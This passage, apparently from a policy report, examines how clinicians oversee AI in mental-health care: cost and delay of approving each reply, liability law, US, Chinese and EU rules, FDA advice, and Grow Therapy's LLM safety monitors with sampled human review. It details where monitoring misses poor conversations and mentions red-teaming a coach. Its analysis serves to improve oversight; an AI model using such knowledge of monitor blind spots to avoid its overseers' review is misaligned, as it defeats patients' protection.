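The service has more than 25,000 clinicians, so reading every conversation would take each of them about seven minutes a month. Holding all the conversations themselves would take each about 42 minutes. At an assumed $100 an hour, the reading would cost roughly $290,000 a month, or a little over $8 per conversation. That is a lot of money for a small company, but it's hard to call it impossible for a network of this size, so cost alone doesn't settle whether a clinician should be in every interaction.

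The average hides some difficulties. These clinicians already have clients, so seven minutes of reading would take time from something else. Denise's own therapist is the best person to read her conversation, because they know what she means by "a fraud", but a therapist whose clients write every night would have far more than seven minutes of reading.

Growth is a bigger problem. Part of a chatbot's appeal is that an extra conversation costs almost nothing, but under this rule it would cost $8. If the number of conversations grew tenfold and the number of clinicians stayed the same, each clinician would have over an hour of reading a month. These figures also depend on having a network of clinicians to share the work, and the company behind a general-purpose chatbot would have to hire one.

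### The wait for approval

Another drawback of approval before sending is that a clinician must be available when each reply is due. A clinician has to approve a Sunday reply that day, whereas a review of the conversation afterwards can wait until Monday morning.

A big service can manage this. Its 35,000 conversations a month average about 48 an hour, day and night. At ten minutes of approval each, they would keep eight reviewers constantly busy. Eight wouldn't be enough in practice, because messages arrive unevenly and the queue would keep growing. With ten on duty, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about six seconds for a free reviewer. Approving each reply takes another 30 seconds, so Denise would get it a little over half a minute after the software wrote it. Busy evenings would need more people. Keeping ten seats filled around the clock takes roughly fifty staff,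 more than the table suggests.

A small clinic would have more trouble. If its only reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the same kind of calculation gives an average wait of four and a half minutes before the reviewer opens a message. If the reviewer is busy only half the time, the wait falls to 30 seconds, but the clinic is paying for the reviewer to be idle the other half. At night the clinic may have nobody on duty, so the reply will wait until morning.

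The worst case is Denise's message at two in the morning saying that she would rather not wake up. The software may have a suitable reply ready, including a crisis line number, but no clinician available to approve it. A sensible rule would let the software immediately send a message that clinicians wrote in advance while it calls a person. But supporters who accept this exception concede that holding a message back is sometimes more dangerous than sending it before a clinician has read it.

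Whether approval feels slow depends on what the patient had before. Requiring a person to approve each message slows a chatbot down, but it can be faster than having that person write every reply. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said that response times fell by half when volunteers sent AI drafts instead of writing everything themselves. A patient used to waiting until the next session would hardly mind waiting half a minute for approval.

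### Someone to answer for a mistake

The argument from accountability is that if the chatbot harms Denise, she should be able to complain about a person who has something to lose. It doesn't depend on the clinician catching any errors.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that AI has no legal personality, so a patient can't sue it. The Taskforce, which is chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, published this conclusion in July 2026 in a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement doesn't bind the courts, though judges are likely to consider it.

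The company that made the software can also be hard to hold liable. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, but Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a clinician uses may not.

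A clinician is much easier to hold accountable because they have a name, a duty of care to the patient, a licence that can be revoked and, usually, insurance. That accountability gives them a reason to read carefully. A clinician can also sit down with Denise and explain what went wrong.

English courts would probably judge the clinician by the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the clinician did. That opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co explain that a clinician who doesn't understand the tool, or doesn't properly oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. Refusing to use AI can also be negligent. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours.

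Still, putting a clinician into every interaction doesn't guarantee that a harmed patient gets compensation. If the clinician reasonably relied on software that was wrong, the clinician wasn't negligent and the claim against them fails. The patient must also show what would probably have happened with proper care, which may be hard if nobody can reproduce what the software would have written.

A hospital has a duty to treat its patients safely, and it can't escape that duty by giving the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. An NHS patient might therefore have a good claim for compensation against the hospital even if no clinician ever saw the patient's conversation with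 the AI. But a hospital can't be struck off as a doctor can, so supporters of having a clinician in every interaction can say that some of the deterrent is missing.

The argument for a clinician in every interaction is stronger for apps that people buy directly. Lawyers, regulators and medical defence organisations met at the Ada Lovelace Institute in March 2026 and discussed the concern that these apps can influence decisions with little professional oversight, leaving it unclear who is responsible for harm.

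### When the clinician takes the blame for the machine

A clinician who is easy to sue may be held liable for other people's mistakes. Critics call such a person a "liability sink", someone who takes the legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes how doctors may face a negligence claim if they reject correct advice from AI software. They are also the obvious target if they follow advice that turns out to be wrong, although they had no part in designing the system and may barely understand how it reached its answer. The society defends doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in having others bear the cost.

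The society's two invented cases illustrate shared responsibility well, but neither is a pure example of a doctor taking the blame for an error nobody could catch. In the first, software recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin for a 69-year-old woman who has recently been ill with diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP agrees, and a week later she is in hospital with a serious bleed. The GP could have questioned the dose, and the society says the developer should be liable too. In the second, software finds nothing wrong on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist who is reassured by this also reports nothing significant. The patient turns out to have lung cancer. The X-ray did show an abnormality, and the society says both the radiologist and the developer should be liable.

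A therapist who approves chatbot messages all evening is a better example of a liability sink. Suppose one of the messages harms Denise, and the therapist had thirty seconds to read it. A court might decide that no reasonable reviewer would have caught the problem in that time, and Denise's claim against the therapist would fail. Or it might decide that thirty seconds was not proper oversight, and hold the therapist liable for what was really the employer's staffing decision. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. A therapist who did that would need far more than thirty seconds per message, and the employer would have to revise its staffing table.

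A promise that a clinician approves everything can protect the company at least as well as it protects the patient. Participants at the Ada Lovelace Institute meeting noted that describing a product as "decision support" helps leave liability with the clinician. Medical Protection pointed out in the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) that suppliers' contracts sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. Not every company favours this arrangement. At a meeting of eight organisations, most of them health AI companies, participants raised the liability-sink problem themselves, though they preferred clearer guidance to new legislation.

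Medical Protection wants the UK to legislate to treat AI systems as products and make their developers and suppliers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The model is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026. The directive covers software and lets courts presume a defect if one is at least probable and proving it would be excessively difficult.

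The National Commission's final report, in September 2026, recognised the liability-sink risk and took the view that professionals should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomed both points but was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on product liability law, Healthcare Management reported. The Commission instead recommended dividing responsibilities among manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out what each must do to control risks, so that front-line staff aren't left with full responsibility for them once a product is in use. The Commission also asked the health department to bring organisations together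 to make sure patients have access to redress. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, is separately reviewing product liability.

The Commission's principle about unmanageable risks is a problem for the accountability argument. If a reviewer can't realistically catch a certain kind of error, blaming them for it would be unfair, so accountability is no reason to put a reviewer there. Supporters can respond by demanding conditions such as enough time per message, information about where the software tends to fail, and the authority to stop using it, but these would raise the cost of review. Holding developers liable would help patients harmed by defective software whether or not a clinician had read the message first.

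## Laws that require a human decision at particular steps

Clinicians who read every message spend a lot of time on routine exchanges they wouldn't have changed. A legislature can instead require a human decision only at the steps where a mistake would do the most damage, and allow software to handle the rest. Under such a law, a chatbot might take Denise's history and coach her between sessions, but only a clinician could refuse her request for insurance coverage of twelve more sessions.

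A rule about a named step is easier to enforce than a general duty to oversee, because an inspector can ask who refused an insurance request and check the file. But legislators have to know in advance which steps are dangerous. A rule about insurance refusals doesn't protect a patient who tells a chatbot that she repainted the kitchen at three in the morning, a possible sign of mania.

Lawmakers wrote the existing rules at different times and for different reasons. Some require a clinician to make the decision, some require only that someone be able to intervene, and some that sound protective don't require any human involvement.

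### Refusing to pay for treatment

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when an insurer reviews whether the care a clinician has requested is medically necessary. Software may not "deny, delay or modify" care even partly on those grounds, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024). A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, must make the decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

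A program could therefore approve Denise's twelve sessions in a second. If the program would refuse them or allow only six, the request has to go to someone who understands depression.

Under older wording that remains in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), "no individual" other than a suitable licensed professional may deny or modify a request for care. An insurer might have argued that this rule didn't cover software, because a program isn't an individual. SB 1120 removes that argument. The state insurance department's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), also applies the law's standards to the companies that insurers hire to do their reviews. Violations can bring civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024).

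One reason to let software approve a treatment request but not refuse one is that a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. The insurer also saves money when it refuses, so it has less reason to look for wrong refusals.

Another reason is that a clinician has already recommended the care being approved. Denise's therapist examined her and requested the sessions. Refusing them overrules the therapist, and it seems reasonable to leave that decision to someone with comparable training. This argument is weaker when the treating clinician is wrong or earns more by providing more care. Automatic approval of an unnecessary operation can lead to a patient being injured, and SB 1120 wasn't written to address that danger.

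The text is less clear than the principle. It also allows only a licensed professional to make "a determination of medical necessity", which arguably includes an approval. But the ban on software lists only denial, delay and modification, so the more natural reading is that software may approve alone.

If Denise's plan doesn't cover couples therapy, the law still lets a program issue a refusal on that ground, because it isn't a medical judgement. Like other state insurance rules, the law may not help her at all if her employer funds the plan itself.

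Several states passed similar laws in 2025, with differences in wording that matter:

- Maryland's HB 820 follows California in barring AI from denying, delaying or modifying care.
- Nebraska's LB 77 says that AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds.
- Texas's SB 815 bars automated systems from making such a refusal "wholly or partly".
- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and to use independent medical judgement.

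If software recommends that an insurer refuse to cover a patient's treatment sessions and a doctor agrees, Nebraska's law seems to allow the refusal as long as the doctor adds their own judgement. The insurer would find the refusal harder to defend in Texas, because the software arguably made part of the decision.

### A signature in 1.2 seconds

All these laws assume that the doctor who signs a refusal has thought about it. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system checked each test or procedure against a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't on the list, a doctor could sign the refusal as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file.

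At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours.

Cigna replied that the reviews took place after patients had received the care, so nobody went without treatment. This is a fair point, and it makes the case a poor guide to what happens when an insurer refuses treatment in advance, though patients could still get the bill. Cigna also described the system as simple sorting technology, not AI, used to pay doctors faster for routine and fairly cheap procedures. That doesn't help the supporters of these laws much. If doctors signed this quickly for a basic matching program, there is little reason to expect them to slow down for a more sophisticated one that usually looks right.

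SB 1120 requires more than a doctor's signature. A doctor can't consider a patient's history and circumstances in 1.2 seconds, so refusals made that quickly would probably break the law. Arizona's requirement of individual review seems to address such refusals even more directly. But SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum review time, and a patient who receives a refusal letter can't tell how long the doctor took.

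Regulators could check compliance using insurers' computer systems, which can record when a doctor opened a file and when the doctor signed. They could also look at how often doctors disagree with the software, although a low rate could mean either careless doctors or good software. JCOTS's *AI in Healthcare* (2025), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, makes the general point that a human in the loop isn't a sufficient safeguard. It recommends that the law specify requirements for the people in that role and make clear who is liable.

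### Writing a prescription

Most countries already allow only licensed people to prescribe, so few legislatures have needed a separate rule about AI. China's 2022 trial rules on internet medicine are an exception. They require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally, and they forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace the doctor in the consultation.

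The same rules forbid supplying a drug before the doctor has prescribed it. This suggests regulators were worried about online pharmacies that sold the drug first and produced the paperwork afterwards, a problem that doesn't depend on how good the software is.

On paper this is stricter than SB 1120, because software may not give even a favourable answer alone. If Denise wanted to renew an antidepressant through a Chinese internet hospital, software might ask about side effects, but a doctor would have to write even a routine renewal. The rule is less clear about whether software may draft a prescription for the doctor to check. "Automatically" could mean without a doctor, or it could cover any prescription that a program fills in. Under the first meaning, a busy online doctor could approve drafts as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed refusals. Utah, by contrast, has an agreement that lets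 one company's software renew some prescriptions.

### When someone talks about suicide

Laws in New York and California specify what companion chatbot companies must do when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but neither state's law requires anyone at the company to read the conversation.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. Companies that offer AI companions there must make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must refer those users to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

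California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* reports that its safety rules apply when a user shows signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. The rules include a notice that refers the user to a crisis line. Companies must publish their protocols and, from July 2027, tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

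If Denise were using a companion chatbot at two in the morning, either law would require it to show her a number she could call to reach a trained person. If she didn't call, the chatbot could keep talking to her without anyone knowing what she had said.

China came close to requiring more in its draft rules on human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025. The draft required companies to intervene when a user showed extreme emotion or addiction, and to offer comforting words and professional help when they saw a serious risk to life or property. When a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the company had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The text is in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025).

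The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, don't mention a human takeover. Article 13 requires the company to intervene with "necessary measures", such as providing help, when a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa). The company must still promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. Regulators also removed human takeovers from the topics a company's safety assessment must cover.

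Regulators may have decided that services with millions of users couldn't find enough people to take over. The final rules still require staff in proportion to the size and type of the service. They also require services to collect an emergency contact for every user. The draft required this, at registration, only for minors and elderly users.

China brings a person into the crisis, but that person may be Denise's sister. She could drive over and sit with Denise, which no hotline can do, but she has no training, and Denise may not want her to know. Some users will have listed a partner who is part of the problem as their emergency contact, and others may say less to a chatbot that can report them to their families. The American laws avoid these risks, but they rely on the user to seek help, which someone in crisis may be unable to do.

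China's rules on AI companions cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not question-answering or work assistants that don't offer it. A company that provides health care through a covered service must also follow the health authorities' rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small amount for a large company, where a violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results.

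The duty in China's draft to hand the conversation over to a person would have needed more detail to be useful, since the draft didn't say what training that person had to have. Chase Chick, who runs the AI company Gray Sky AI, told an FDA meeting in November 2025 that the human in the loop should be a licensed clinician whenever an AI product gives health care support. A member of the FDA's panel asked how to stop companies from meeting such a rule with too few staff. Chick answered that the rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that those professionals should answer for failures, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Making them answer for failures could turn them into the liability sinks that critics of constant review warn about.

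### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't pick out a single decision. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Suppose a clinic in Europe used high-risk software to adjust Denise's sleep schedule each week. In proportion to the risk, the person overseeing it would have to be able to:

- understand what the software can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely;
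- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have overruled it;
- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether "five hours" means time in bed or time asleep;
- decide not to use the software, or override or reverse what it has done;
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires the clinic to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

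None of this requires anyone to approve Denise's schedule before she follows it. The act does require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but that rule applies to certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. For medical software, Article 14 is mostly about what the overseer is *able* to do. A clinic could comply even if its overseer rarely looked, although a regulator might then ask whether the oversight was effective. This flexibility is useful because the article covers both software that measures tumours and software that sorts emergency calls, and a duty to approve every output would suit some systems much better than others.

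Article 14 applies to medical devices through the EU's older device law. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment, but a wellness chatbot that makes no medical claim usually doesn't. Systems for sorting emergency patients are on a separate list of high-risk uses.

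The oversight duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The act originally set a start date of August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves it to 2 August 2028. The date for the separate list that includes emergency triage is 2 December 2027. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices through device law instead of applying the high-risk rules directly. If that proposal passes, Article 14 may never apply to these devices in its present form. Existing device law already requires makers to control the risks of their products, but it has no equivalent list of what an overseer must be able to do.

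### The FDA's imaginary patient

The FDA hasn't made a rule about where a clinician must act in AI therapy. The closest thing to one is non-binding advice from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which went through the question step by step at its 6 November 2025 meeting on generative AI devices for mental health.

The FDA presented its Digital Health Advisory Committee with an invented patient with major depression who is often tearful and has repeatedly turned down therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a device based on a large language model that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient then uses it alone at home. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) specifies that the device is for adults aged 22 or over who aren't currently in therapy.

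The committee saw benefits in this, including earlier access to help in rural areas, and placed most of the human involvement at particular steps. Before prescribing, a clinician should evaluate the patient fully and look for physical causes. Denise's exhaustion and low mood, for example, could come from an underactive thyroid, which takes a blood test to detect. The clinician and patient should also agree in advance what will happen if the symptoms get worse. Members suggested a one-tap button that connects the patient to more support, and a way for the prescriber to see how the patient is using the device.

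That amounts to a checkpoint at the start, a plan for emergencies and some information sent back to a clinician. The committee didn't ask for a clinician to approve each reply. It wanted testing to begin under clinicians' supervision and proceed in stages, with attention to how often the device missed a safety problem.

The FDA then reduced the clinician's role in the scenario in stages. In the first version, people with an existing diagnosis could buy the device without a prescription. The committee would consider this only for mild depression, with a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis and evidence as strong as for supervised use. In the second, the device diagnosed and treated depression in people who had never seen a clinician about it. Members thought this much riskier because diagnosis involves ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and they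 didn't believe the AI systems of the time could do this reliably. They were most worried about the third version, which handled several conditions related to sadness.

Some members said it may be important for trials to show that a device working alone does as well as one with human involvement. Few trials have compared the two directly, and this advice gives companies that want to remove the clinician a reason to run one.

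For patients aged 21 or younger, the committee wanted continuous clinician oversight, even with a prescription, and large trials run by specialists. It was very uncomfortable with any version that young people could use without a clinician.

Some people at the meeting doubted that putting a clinician at the right step would be enough. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminding users they are talking to a machine can't overcome automation bias, and that regulators may have to limit what the machine is allowed to do. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies could use an FDA authorisation to avoid responsibility when an autonomous device harmed someone. His warning is a reason to question bills like California's vetoed SB 903, which would have treated FDA clearance as a substitute for a professional's approval.

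### A pilot instead of an authorisation

The FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health by Moen's September count, but one such product has reached patients with the agency's knowledge. In August the FDA admitted Limbic, which makes the NHS referral chatbot, to a pilot called TEMPO. The pilot exempts selected devices from authorisation before sale while their makers collect evidence from real use.

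In Limbic's service, Unpacked, an AI voice agent gives people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Clinicians review patients' progress and the content of the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. TEMPO accepts only devices for outpatient treatment and requires a clinician to supervise that treatment, as the consultancy and law firm Manatt explains in *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

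Nobody approves the agent's words before the patient hears them, so clinicians are strictly on the loop, although Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, describes them as in the loop. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes another layer of software that checks each draft reply and sends at-risk patients to a human. The service also excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and those over 80 who show signs of frailty. These exclusions are also a human decision, made once for a whole group of patients. They work only if somebody identifies the patients they apply to, including those who become suicidal after they start using the service.

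The protection will also depend on how many patients each clinician supervises. Harper says the service can support far more patients because it depends less on the supply of clinicians. That is a good reason to want the service, but it also raises questions about the clinicians' workload.

MedTech Dive reports that a second participant, SonderMind, plans to offer an app for anxiety and depression alongside therapy or medication. State bans like the one in Illinois may complicate such services, because participation in a federal pilot doesn't obviously override them.

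The FDA may extend the approach. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. The paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny devices at each level of risk would get, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Until then, the human involvement in each product will depend largely on what its maker proposes and the agency accepts.

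The table puts the rules side by side, along with the committee's advice, which binds nobody.

| Rule | Step | Who must act | What AI may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or reducing care on medical grounds | A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional | Approve the request, on the more natural reading |
| Texas SB 815 | Refusing care on medical grounds | A person, with no automated system making any part of the decision | Administrative work and fraud detection |
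| China's 2022 rules on online care | Prescribing | The doctor who sees the patient | Supporting work, but neither the consultation nor the prescription |
| New York's companion law and California SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | No particular person; the company must have a system that refers the user to a crisis service | Detect the risk, show the referral and continue the conversation |
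| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | A user is clearly in a life-threatening situation | The company, which must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Comfort the user and continue the conversation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet in force for medical devices) | Use of a high-risk system | An overseer who is able to override or stop it | Produce outputs without approval of each one |
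| FDA committee's advice on a prescription device for adults | Before the prescription, and if symptoms get worse | A clinician, who evaluates the patient and agrees a plan for emergencies | Conduct therapy sessions at home |
| FDA's TEMPO pilot, as Limbic applies it | The whole course of treatment | A clinician, who reviews sessions, receives alerts and can take over | Conduct each session without approval of its replies |

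## How designers choose the steps that need a clinician

An AI-enabled pathway includes many steps that no law covers, such as a change to a sleep schedule, and the clinic that builds it has to decide which of these a clinician should check. A check is worth adding only where its benefit outweighs the expense, the wait for patients and the risk that the clinician will replace a good decision with a worse one.

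### A formula for one check

The trade-off can be written as a formula. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, because few clinics could measure everything in it. A clinician's check is worth making when

p·d·H > (1 − p)·r·G + c + D

The left side is the good that the check can be expected to do:

- p is the chance that the AI's output contains a harmful error;
- d is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error;
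- H is the harm this avoids.

The right side is what the check can be expected to cost:

- r is the chance that the reviewer wrongly overturns a correct output;
- G is the harm that this does;
- c is the cost of the reviewer's time;
- D is the harm done by the delay.

The designer must measure clinicians' time and harm to patients on the same scale, and so must decide how much of a clinician's time preventing a dangerous drug reaction justifies. The comparison is uncomfortable, but anyone who sets a staffing budget already makes it.

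The routine renewal of a drug that an adult has taken for years without trouble is less risky than a first antidepressant for a 15-year-old, because antidepressants can increase suicidal thoughts in some young people. Suppose that for both decisions the reviewer corrects 60% of harmful errors (d = 0.6) and wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs (r = 0.02). A wrongly overturned output does 100 units of harm (G), and the reviewer's time costs 10 units (c).

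| | Routine renewal | First antidepressant for a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error (p) | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Harm avoided by correcting it (H) | 500 | 5,000 |
| Benefit of the check | 1.5 | 90 |
| Cost of the check | About 12, plus delay | About 12, plus delay |

On these numbers, nobody should check each renewal. Even a reviewer who caught every error would raise the benefit only to 2.5. Making the review free and instant wouldn't help either, because the reviewer would still do about 2 units of harm by overturning correct renewals and only 1.5 units of good by correcting wrong ones.

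The teenager's prescription needs a check, which would be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught only 8% of errors. But if the nearest clinician had no appointments for two months and the wait did more than 78 units of harm, the check would do more harm than good. The clinic should probably look for a clinician who is available sooner before it gives up on the check.

d is the easiest number to overestimate, since experiments show that reviewers often miss errors that look plausible. d also depends on c, because a reviewer with more time can catch more errors. When Cigna's doctors signed refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds, their time cost almost nothing, but they can't have caught many errors.

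The formula leaves out some benefits of review. Patients may want a person to answer for a decision, and designers learn about the software from each error a reviewer finds. These are good reasons to check a sample of renewals even when checking all of them would be wasteful.

Some designers sort tasks by type instead. *AI in behavioral healthcare*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the technology chief of the behavioural health company InStride, would give AI a lot of freedom over scheduling and billing, leave the final decision on treatment plans to clinicians, and rule out unsupervised AI contact with patients in sensitive contexts. The formula gives much the same answer for billing and treatment plans. The ban on unsupervised contact is harder to justify with the formula, because most coaching messages could do little harm and the designer may be able to find the dangerous ones without having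 someone supervise every one.

### A physician between the interview and the advice

Google's researchers put a checkpoint at the moment when an interview turns into medical advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a research system called g-AMIE that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual advice. A consultation has four steps:

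1. The software asks about symptoms and medical history until it can list possible diagnoses, then asks further questions to tell them apart.
2. Before each reply goes out, another program checks it for individual medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities yet.
3. After the interview, the software writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
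4. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

Vedadi and colleagues class this as Level I in the American Medical Association's scheme. The physician can review later, so nobody has to be on duty while the patient types. The telehealth company Alan chose a more demanding arrangement for its chatbot Mo, in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

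The Google team tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, with actors as patients. The actors also presented each case to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. The overseeing physicians didn't know whether software or a person had done the interview.

According to an automated scorer, the leading diagnosis after oversight was correct in 82% of g-AMIE's cases, 53% of the physicians' cases, and 63% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The overseers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study.

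The overseers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in fewer than 7% of cases and reduced it in 22%. Independent physicians judged that the overseers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases. But the overseers consistently corrected details that the software had fabricated or reproduced incorrectly, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations.

This is a reason to doubt that r is 0.02. If reviewers overturned 20% of correct outputs, the cost of checking a renewal would rise from 12 units to about 30. The teenager's prescription would still be worth checking, because the benefit would be 90 units and the cost 29. However, a lower rating for a list of diagnoses isn't the same as harm to a patient, so a clinic couldn't use the study to set r.

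The overseers' edits generally improved the human interviewers' diagnoses. This may be partly statistical, since weak work has more room to improve, but it also makes sense that reviewers add most when the work is worse than their own. On diagnosis, g-AMIE and its overseers didn't achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people and software together do better than either could alone.

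The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the clinicians. Physicians are not used to taking a history without discussing a diagnosis, and nobody had trained them for it. The overseers had no specific training in their task either, and complained that they couldn't easily contact the patient. All the authors work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the study.

A related version of the system has interviewed real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report on 100 adults who used it before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version could tell patients about possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment, before their own clinician had seen the list. To make up for that, a physician watched every conversation live by screen sharing. The physician had to stop the conversation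 if the patient:

- seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or others;
- became very distressed because of the chat;
- might come to clinical harm;
- asked to stop.

The supervising physicians didn't need to stop any of the 100 conversations. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a problem that occurs in up to about 3% of conversations. The supervisor did correct the software once, when it described a past operation as still to come.

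The study also shows how a sensible plan can fail in an ordinary clinic. The team excluded mental health complaints because nobody had tested the system on them, but one participant turned out to want help with a mental health problem that wasn't the stated reason for the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the AI's transcript or summary before seeing the patient, and the appointment could go ahead anyway. With g-AMIE, a physician must at least open the file and sign off before the patient gets any advice.

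### Limits, alarms and samples in a therapy service

A physician can easily sign one treatment plan, but an AI coach sends many short replies between therapy sessions. Grow Therapy, the US company whose AI conversations were the source of the earlier staffing estimates, doesn't ask clinicians to approve them. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, which describes how the company oversees its AI coach instead, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) consider approval of every message impractical and possibly less safe, because people are bad at watching for rare errors.

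Much of the clinicians' work takes place before launch. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which tell it not to change treatment plans, recommend medication, suggest diagnoses, guide anyone through trauma or handle a crisis. They also wrote test conversations with simulated clients. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. Therapists tried out the coach, and an outside security company tried to make it break its rules.

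A separate language model checks each of the client's messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence at home. If the concern is fairly low, the system asks whether the client is safe and suggests sources of support. If it is high, the system pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line number and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again.

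The alert appears in the therapist's online portal. If Denise wrote at two in the morning that she would rather not wake up, her therapist might not see the alert until breakfast, and Denise would be relying on the crisis line until then.

After each conversation, another language model scores it for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians then review some of the conversations, giving priority to safety alerts and sampling low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily. They also read a random sample of conversations that the software didn't flag.

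Clinicians judged flagged conversations to be of lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues give the ratio but not the rates behind it. In an invented example with the same ratio, the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 8% of the flagged conversations and 2% of the others are poor.

| | Conversations | Poor conversations | Number a clinician must read to find one |
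|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 80 | About 12 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 180 | 50 |

Flagging saves clinicians a lot of reading, but in this example the software passed more than two-thirds of the poor conversations. A clinic that reviewed only flagged conversations would miss these, so it also needs the random sample, even though most of the conversations in it will be fine.

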